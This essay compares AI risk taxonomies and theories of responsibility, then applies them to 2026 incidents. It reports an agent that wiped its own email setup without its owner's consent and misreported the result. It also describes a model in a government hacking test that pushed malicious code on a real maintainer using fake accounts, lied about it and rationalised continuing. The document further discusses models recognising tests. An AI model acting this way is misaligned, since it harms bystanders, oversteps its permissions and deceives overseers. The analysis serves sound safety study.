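These are close to the subject areas that Shah and colleagues decided against. The code lists causes separately, as possible sources of systemic risk. These include misalignment, collusion and conflict between AI systems, weak human oversight and the number of people using a model. An assessor can therefore connect one kind of harm to several causes, including some that sociotechnical writers emphasise, without deciding which is the main one.

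CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must always assess these four risks and are expected to identify others. The code's examples of what to consider include threats to democratic processes, economic security and the environment, as well as the concentration of power. But a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models to count as systemic. Even very large harm from millions of ordinary assistants would be difficult to classify as systemic.

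The company that provides the model has to act on all four risks. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warned that the legal threshold, based on the computing used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models. The chapter applies to providers of models, not to a bank or hospital that builds a product with one, though it asks providers to cooperate with such businesses.

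The EU's categories mostly concern what one model might do, but its intervention applies to a whole group, like the five firms. A company that carries out an expensive safety assessment is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to do the same. Critch recommends this sort of change, and the EU made it without process-based categories. However, each provider decides whether the risk from its own model is acceptable. If three providers each accepted an independent 5% risk, society would face a combined risk of 14.3%, which a careful assessment of any one model would not reveal.

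The drafters also wanted public bodies to do more. Their statement recommended expanding the AI safety unit at the EU's AI Office to 100 people and setting up a reporting channel for whistleblowers. They also complained that nobody at the office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and considering what these meant for its work. A company can be required to assess its model, but someone outside the company has to notice when the assessments test for the wrong thing.

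The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* includes more of the risks that DeepMind leaves out. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. According to a footnote, the EU uses the same term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack is therefore a systemic risk in the EU's code but falls under malicious use in the international report, which could easily confuse an official who reads both.

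The report's category of malfunctions combines two things that Shah and colleagues separate: reliability problems, such as an assistant giving misleading advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. This grouping is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what can go wrong. It is less useful for choosing defences, because tests that find honest errors may not work on a system that recognises when it is being tested. The report notes that such recognition has become more common.

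The report is for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, so its categories do not identify who should act. Its chapter on managing risks covers developers' safeguards and measures to make society more resilient. It also describes how competitive pressure can lead developers to put speed before risk management, but such pressure is not one of the report's three categories.

The second edition also has a narrower scope than the first, which covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. It is meant to complement other assessments of these topics, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. This is another division of labour, but here the report names a body that might cover the omitted topics.

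### Company frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks are the documents most directly tied to action, because they set out what a developer will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of advanced models. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, describes the version published in April, which was still the latest in September. Its categories are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment. Misalignment was previously a separate, exploratory category. Combining the two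 may make sense for a developer, since a model that does much of the company's research would have many opportunities to act against the company. The change also shows that categories based on remedies need regular revision, and the framework has had four editions in 23 months.

Each category has thresholds for what a model can do. For example, Google has one for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Another applies when the use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. This threshold is unusual because it measures the speed of AI progress instead of the ability of a model. Google can apply safeguards only to its own models, but the progress may be happening across the industry.

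Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still puts its assessments of weapons and cyberattacks under the heading "misuse". The weapons section also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. A company trying to keep weapons from terrorists therefore also has to check whether its model is deceiving it. Shah and colleagues anticipated such cases when they allowed their areas to overlap.

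Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its risk assessment with misalignment in high-stakes settings. It covers whether the company's models have strong hidden capabilities, how likely serious misalignment is, and whether the company's safeguards would limit the harm. It considers internal use separately from use by customers. The report also describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. All of this is well suited to a developer deciding whether its own models are safe to use.

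In these frameworks, the company is usually expected to intervene, and often also judges whether intervention is necessary. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This is a bigger problem if the company is under competitive pressure, because it then has most reason to interpret leniently the thresholds that would delay a release.

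Capability thresholds also make it hard to detect a failure that builds across many models. The management assistants in the Production Web start as useful business software from competing suppliers. None needs to be able to design a weapon or manipulate a population, so each supplier could check its product against a list like Google's and correctly find no reason to stop. Google leaves risks outside its framework to its general AI Principles, which may lead it to change its own product but cannot slow the other suppliers.

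## What the categories say about blame

It is hard to say who is to blame for a disaster like the Production Web, yet the name people give a disaster often suggests an answer before anyone has investigated. Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, whereas he expected one to come from an obvious risk that people had not taken seriously enough. The word therefore excuses those who built and deployed the technology, some of whom almost certainly knew better.

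He did not want to call such a case misuse either, because that suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought most people were somewhat selfish and would accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. A company that takes such a risk is neither unlucky nor malicious, so neither label fits.

### What "accident" and "structural" imply

Several people who replied to Krueger did not think "accident" excused anyone. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associated the word with an obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, and thought engineers usually meant the same. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The presidential commission that investigated it had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. But another commenter answered that people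 in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests nobody was at fault. Usage differs so much between fields that a writer can't count on readers to take "accident" as either allowing for blame or ruling it out.

Shah thought that calling a problem "structural" excuses people more than calling it an "accident", because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He wrote that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX were accidents, and that people do blame Boeing for them. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often more accurate. He worried that people who blame developers will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

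Byrnes also defended the distinction behind the words, which separates cases where an AI system kills everyone and the people who switched it on wanted that from cases where they did not. Newcomers tend to assume that anyone worried about extinction means the intended kind, even after Byrnes has told them many times that he means the unintended kind. Rob Bensinger agreed that people need some way to distinguish outcomes developers intended from those they did not. He would count the case of a would-be dictator who fails to align an AI system as unintended, since the dictator's wishes do not affect what the system does.

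Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that someone had sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. He did not consider a known side effect an accident. When another commenter suggested "recklessness" as a replacement, Bensinger objected that researchers who didn't feel reckless would conclude that the risk was low, and that they would be thinking about the developer's psychology instead of the AI system. This is a good reason to keep blame out of the name of a technical problem, but it does not make the developer's knowledge irrelevant. Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse make a poor pair, because two countries' AI systems could wipe out humanity in a war that fits neither description.

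### Mixed causes and degrees of fault

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed the Uber crash as a risk with structural causes, but added that it could also be well described as an accident because the engineers had been somewhat incompetent. A commenter objected that the engineers had probably realised they were making the car less safe and had prioritised looking good, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Clarke, who co-wrote the post with Whittlestone, agreed that the wording was too strong.

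Clarke also doubted the value of sorting cases by their main cause, because harm so often has mixed causes. One could call a case misuse if it was mostly malice, an accident if it was mostly incompetence, and structural if it was mostly incentives, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" meant. In the Uber case, for example, the engineers might have let the car brake sooner if they had not been under pressure to impress the chief executive. More cautious engineers might have done so despite the pressure. If both are true, changing either factor would have been enough to make the car brake sooner, so it would be meaningless to call the crash 60% incentives and 40% incompetence.

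The comments also include a legal scale that ranks what someone knew and wanted instead of dividing up the causes. This example applies it to a company whose AI agent wrecks a payment network.

| Degree of fault | The company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted to wreck the network |
| Oblique intent | It wanted something else, but knew this would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of this and went ahead |
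| Negligence | It did not know of the chance, but should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

Krueger essentially complains that people use the word in the bottom row for cases that belong in the rows above it. The scale also separates Carlsmith's reckless developer from the deceived one, but it seems to need one more condition. Courts usually call people reckless only if the risk they took was also unreasonable, since otherwise every surgeon would count as reckless. The same condition would protect an AI company that knows of a small danger and works hard to reduce it. TASRA's questions do not protect such a company.

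But the scale can only rank a particular person's state of mind. If a hundred people contributed to the release and each knew a different part of the danger, someone first has to decide whose knowledge counts.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the *problem of many hands* in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He defended personal responsibility and rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming everyone together.

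Responsibility can mean three things. People are *causally* responsible if what they did helped to bring about the harm. They are *morally* responsible if they also deserve blame for it, which normally requires that they could have known better and acted differently. They are *legally* responsible if the law makes them pay or punishes them, which some laws do without requiring fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with legal liability and so overlook other aspects of it, such as who should have to explain what happened.

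A British case shows that a chatbot can help cause a crime without being legally liable for it. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot about the plan, and it had called his purpose "very wise". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. A human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But the law does not treat a chatbot as a person or as capable of a guilty mind, and the judge did not focus on the liability of the company behind it.

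Krook thinks AI agents that hire people through online job platforms will make criminal blame harder to assign. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides to commit a crime and pays several people to carry out harmless-looking steps. The user and the workers all lack criminal intent, and the agent legally cannot have any. Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers liable for public harm.

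#### "Someone else would have done it"

People in a large organisation can often say truthfully that if they had refused to do something, a colleague would have done it instead. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines this excuse, which is particularly relevant to structural risk. Normally, someone counts as a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without them. But if the excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action.

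The one-agent counterfactual raises the same issue. A laboratory that releases an untested model may be right that a competitor would otherwise have released a similar one. This is evidence that changing one laboratory would not reduce the risk much, but it does not excuse the laboratory. Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes can therefore be real even if every agent in them deserves blame. Shah's worry is reasonable as a prediction of how people will use the word "structural", but the concept does not require that use.

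Thompson is also sceptical of officials who plead ignorance or say they had no choice. An executive can be blamed without having foreseen the exact mistake, so long as it was foreseeable that strong incentives to finish quickly would lead to mistakes of that kind. "I had no choice" usually means that all the options were unpleasant. He accepts that this approach has a limit, because the damage can be much greater than what the individuals can fairly be blamed for, even when all their faults are added up.

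#### Machines nobody can predict

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making accountability harder to maintain. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise the four barriers she identified. The first was "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a system. Developers could treat bugs as unavoidable, people could blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies could own software without accepting liability for it.

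Andreas Matthias described a further difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does. If the machine keeps learning, however, the manufacturer and operator may be unable in principle to predict its behaviour, and Matthias concluded that nobody could then fairly hold them responsible. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*. This gap could appear even with a single manufacturer, so it differs from the problem of many hands.

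*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage. It argues that an AI system that works by optimisation cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with designers, deployers and operators. That seems too quick, because a machine's inability to bear blame doesn't mean that some human deserves it. Thompson's point about foreseeing kinds of mistakes is a better answer to Matthias. A company may be unable to predict which instruction its agent will ignore, but if it knows that its agents sometimes ignore instructions, it can't plead ignorance when one does.

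Blame can also fall on the wrong human. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system because they were closest to it. Although Uber's operator was partly at fault, she is a good candidate because the company had removed other safeguards.

### What the theorems prove

Two papers from 2025 examine whether a group can arrange its decisions so that exactly one member is always responsible. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) begin with the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 to argue against it. On Naumov and Tao's strict reading of "could have done otherwise", an agent is responsible for an outcome if,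 at some point beforehand, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

There is *diffusion* if two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome in this sense, and a *gap* if no agent is. TASRA's "diffusion of responsibility" category is broader and could include both.

#### A vote on releasing a model

Suppose three directors, Ann, Ben and Cal, vote openly and in that order on whether to release an AI model, and the majority wins. The company releases it and the release causes a disaster.

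| Ann | Ben | Cal | Who could have guaranteed that the model stayed unreleased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Yes | Cal |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ben and Cal |

If Ann and Ben both vote yes, there is a gap. Ann could have voted no, but the other two could have outvoted her. Ben could have voted no, but Cal could then have voted yes. By the time Cal votes, the outcome is already decided. In the second row, Cal has the deciding vote, so only Cal is responsible. In the third row, Ann has already voted no, so a no from either Ben or Cal would have settled the matter. Both are responsible, which is diffusion.

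If the directors cast paper ballots at the same time, none of them could ever guarantee a result. There would therefore always be a gap, and that is the only reason there would be no diffusion.

#### The price of a single responsible person

Naumov and Tao call an agent a *dictator* at a point in a process if it can guarantee any result still possible. An *elected dictatorship* is a process in which every course of events passes through such a point. Their main theorem is that any process without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If such a process has only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The proof assumes that agents act one after another, that everyone knows all the earlier moves, and that chance plays no part.

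The directors could satisfy the theorem by having Ann choose either Ben or Cal to decide alone. Ann can't determine the result, and only the person she chooses is responsible for it. But an elected dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. In Naumov and Tao's model of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or override the President's veto. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

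*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives a companion theorem on responsibility gaps. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, a process has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem also covers processes in which agents act simultaneously.

Diffusion of responsibility is sometimes the result of a good safeguard, though the theorems make it look like a defect. Suppose a laboratory can release a model only if an outside auditor approves. After a disastrous release, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it. The two-agent theorem implies that the only way to avoid this is to give one of them complete control. The launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles has the same feature. The President must give the order and two officers must turn their keys together, so all three are responsible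 for a launch. If one of them refuses, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, since none of them could have guaranteed a launch. This allocation of responsibility seems right when a launch would be the catastrophe.

#### Why this is not yet blame

The definition measures power over the outcome, which is only part of moral responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so in the paper's model only the uncle could have guaranteed that there was no collision. By the definition, he alone is responsible, even though he drove carefully. Who is responsible can depend on where the analysis begins. This model starts when the light changes, but the lorry driver might have kept a greater distance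 before that.

The gap in the first row of the directors' vote is also misleading if read as a judgment about blame. If all three knew the danger and voted yes, Thompson would hold each of them responsible, because the other two votes don't excuse any of them. Responsibility can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each agent adds to the possible groups of others. In one of its examples, an agent with an 80% chance of stopping the outcome gets a larger share than one with a 40% chance. This division is closer to how people usually think about shared fault, but it still leaves out what the agents knew.

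### An agent that wiped its own email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, to give AI agents email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash said it could reset the whole email account, and it asked her, but not Chris, to confirm before going ahead. The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, which had taken a long time to install, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email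 on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates.

| Candidate | Contribution | What might have prevented the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Natalie | Asked for the deletion and approved the reset | Not asking, or changing the password instead |
| Ash | Carried out the reset | Checking with its owner |
| Chris | Did not set up access controls | Letting only the owner approve destructive commands |
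| The framework's developers | Allowed the agent to run any command | Safer default settings |
| The model's developer | Trained a model that gave in to pressure | Training it to check who has authority |

All five are plausibly causes, but they are not equally to blame. Natalie had been invited to try to break the agents, so she has an excuse that a stranger would not. The framework's developers also seem less to blame than the list suggests, because Shapira and colleagues describe unrestricted access to commands as one of their own choices for the project, which moves some of the responsibility to the people who set up the experiment. The model's developer could have made the mistake less likely but probably could not have ruled it out.

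Ash is the hardest to place. An agent-centric scheme would reasonably start with Ash because it chose a drastic solution and gave a false report of the result. An engineer can try to correct those faults. But Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for the accountability of humans and institutions, and they do not claim that Ash is a moral agent. If people gave Ash a third of the blame, that share would go to something that could not pay for the damage or be ashamed of it. This was Nissenbaum's worry about using the computer as a scapegoat. It seems better to say that Ash holds part of the causal responsibility and that the humans share the accountability.

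The law could settle part of the question of blame without identifying who is most responsible. Shapira and colleagues cite legal scholars who would hold companies liable for defective design, or make them give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. Either rule would give companies a reason to build safer agents.

### Whether anyone had the job

Many people contributed to Ash's reset. A rule written beforehand would not have changed how many were involved, but it could have made someone clearly answerable. If Chris had been the only person allowed to authorise a reset, either the reset would not have happened or everyone would have known whose decision it was. In cases like this, "diffusion of responsibility" mostly describes a failure to assign duties in advance.

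Thompson proposes naming overseers to monitor how an organisation works and recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this work, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people caused the disaster. He says overseers should be independent and well informed, but admits that the two can conflict because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals, because he thinks investigators need to identify personal errors, partly to separate them from faults in the organisation.

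*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) pursues a similar aim mathematically, with laws that make at least one agent responsible for any prohibited outcome. Real laws fall short of this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models and AI systems, but companies that supply the tools agents use often fall into neither category. A tool supplier that notices a dangerous pattern may therefore have no duty under the Act to tell anyone.

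Assigning a duty works only if the person assigned it has enough power to carry it out. Otherwise it creates another crumple zone. A single supplier in the Production Web could accept a duty to prevent human disempowerment and still be unable to stop its competitors. Responsibility is diffuse here because the authority needed to stop them all does not exist yet. Governments could create that authority by agreement, and if they understood the danger and did nothing, they would deserve some of the blame. But deciding how much each government deserved would be another problem of many hands.

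## Two incidents of 2026 under the rival schemes

Neither of the two events in this section was a catastrophe on the scale the schemes were made for. In the first, a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, investigators found no evidence that anyone came to harm. The second, a missile strike on an Iranian school, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Grey and Segerie's threshold is a tenth of humanity. We can use these two cases to test whether people can apply the categories to incomplete evidence and to see which facts the categories leave out, but not to predict how a catastrophe on that scale would unfold.

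### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was running an exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

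In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then looked for software that its target might be using and chose a public project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the code an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

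### Whether the model knew

Someone using an agent-centric scheme would probably call this attack misalignment, since neither Anthropic nor AISI wanted the model to attack a stranger. But Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for harm a system causes knowingly, and Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" that was part of the exercise. If it believed this, the attack counts as a mistake, like the burned-out power line.

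AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the run (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 wrote just before it submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. Mythos 5 then either resumed the task, with another program simulating the internet, or answered questions about the situation.

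With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it went on attacking, or preparing to, in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

The usual remedy for a mistake is to supply the missing facts, but doing so made no difference in these replays. This shows that ignorance was not what kept the attack going, though it doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew the truth in July, when it had less information. Misalignment therefore seems the better category for anyone who classifies failures by their remedy. The explicit ban did help in 22 of the 25 trials, which counts against the view that only retraining would have worked.

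Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in *motivated reasoning*, meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it continue. They found 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and none for thinking the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes took 2026 timestamps as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. It also argued that no responsible exercise would involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

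Self-serving reasoning falls between knowing and not knowing, so two careful people could classify the case differently. Anthropic changed its mind about three similar incidents from its own tests. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures because its models had said they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs.

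Sorting by technical cause is harder still, because Kenton and colleagues' scheme requires knowing whether the designers rewarded the wrong thing or the model learned the wrong goal from good rewards. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause was training that favours finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in its own incident and found no single cause.

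### Replacing the model

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an uninvolved party to solve its task. This comes close to testing the one-agent counterfactual directly, since it changes the agent and keeps the circumstances the same.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
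| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The choice of agent made an enormous difference, so the attack itself does not look like one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes.

Not all of the low figures are evidence of restraint. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising a test, while Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that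 in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2.

The rates also depend on the scenario. In a test based on one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still far above 1%.

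A process-based classifier could still look beyond the attack to the way organisations test models. AISI describes its settings as common practice. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues cite other incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Perhaps competition improves models faster than testers can update their precautions. But AISI has since tightened its controls, and nothing so far suggests that a competitor will force it to loosen them. Without such pressure, "process" may be too strong a word for the slowness of several organisations to take a precaution.

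One detail does fit a process-based scheme better than the others. An agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Shutting down one run might not end an attack that passes from one agent to the next.

### The model or the test

AISI's August report lists four contributing factors. The first is the model's persistence in pursuing its goal. The other three mostly concern the test. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had built real-time monitoring. Nobody told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. AISI adds that faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some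 runs where the agent had everything it needed.

The October investigation is about the model, but Järviniemi and colleagues begin by saying that alignment is only one of the necessary measures. The post that accompanied their report, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), states that test environments must prevent harm even if the models misbehave.

Anthropic's emphasis moved in the same direction. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted an Anthropic statement about the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's own incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do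 harm for the sake of a narrow task. Its October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examines the model's conduct, but opens by explaining that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off.

The two organisations therefore largely agree about what contributed to the incident. Blocking internet access would have kept the agent away from the maintainer, and most other models would probably have left the maintainer alone. As with the braking in the Uber case, changing either the access or the model would have been enough.

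Outsiders can still describe it in very different ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The subject of his sentence is an organisation, whereas most headlines were about Claude.

TASRA, Critch and Russell's taxonomy, gives three answers here, depending on who counts as the creator. If the creator is AISI, which set up the agents, the harm was bigger than expected, because AISI did not expect its exercise to affect outsiders. If the creator is Anthropic, the category may be wilful indifference, because the company openly warns that AI is dangerous. If neither was primarily accountable, the category is diffusion of responsibility. The last answer seems the most sensible, but none of the three categories records that the model lied to people.

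Coders using the MIT causal taxonomy can record an AI cause and an intentional act, but the timing is harder to classify. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5, but AISI was testing it in a configuration that nobody could buy. Coders could reasonably disagree about whether the incident happened before or after deployment.

An organisational scheme would treat AISI much as the crash investigators treated Uber. Both organisations switched off an existing safeguard for a practical reason without fully replacing it. AISI also did not monitor its runs live, just as Uber did not monitor its operators live. In line with this account, AISI is restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and checking that tasks have a permitted solution. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also paused some external hacking tests. The pause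 may reduce the danger from tests, but it also reduces what outsiders can learn about the models. The organisational account does not explain why five of the seven models stayed within the exercise.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. At least 123 of the dead were children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter's headline is too strong, because the officials named AI as only one of four factors.

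The Pentagon has not confirmed this. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which also mentions ignored warnings.

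AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

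#### What the schemes make of it

These reports do not suggest that an AI system was pursuing a goal of its own. If Maven recommended the school because its images were old, then in DeepMind's terms it made a mistake, and an engineer would try to give it current data or make it flag old data. That would be worth doing, but the category of mistakes does not cover the staffing cuts or the warnings.

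AI may also have made no difference to the choice of target, since human analysts with the same old images might have picked the same building. In that case, one classifier would leave Minab out of a list of AI incidents, while another would include it because the software may have set the pace of targeting. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so they could have spent longer on each target, but the rate suggests there may have been little time to look for newer images.

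Under TASRA, the strike falls under state weaponisation, because people who build a targeting system for a war intend harm and these people were working for a state. This is an odd result, since a deliberate massacre would fall into the same category. If the test were whether they intended to harm these children, the answer would presumably be no, and the strike might count as wilful indifference or merely as worse than expected.

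The legal scale of fault separates these possibilities better, but applying it requires facts that are not public. If an officer received a credible warning that the building was a school and approved the strike anyway, that would be at least reckless. If the warning never reached the officer, negligence by whoever should have passed it on is more likely. Amodei's remark about the human who makes the final decision does not settle the matter, because an officer who approved a target from old images, without the staff who used to check them, could become another moral crumple zone.

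A process-based account would start with speed. Armed forces that choose targets faster gain an advantage, so commanders may remove checks that slow them down, and their opponents may do the same. This is plausible, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised a similar worry in 2019. But the reports on Minab do not identify a competitor that forced the US military to go faster, and a recent photograph might have saved the school. The avalanche comparison is still useful, because with more than 1,000 targets in a day there could easily have been another error elsewhere on the list.

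The organisational scheme fits the reported causes best. The Pentagon had chances to prevent the strike by updating its intelligence, filling staff gaps and heeding warnings. The scheme would also lead investigators to ask who was responsible for checking how old the images were. But it could make the software seem irrelevant before anyone outside the Pentagon knows what the software recommended.

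### The two incidents side by side

| Scheme | Incident | Category | Party it points to | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-centric | AISI test | Misalignment, or a mistake if the model believed its target was simulated | Mythos 5, and Anthropic as its developer | Better training, and tests for motivated reasoning |
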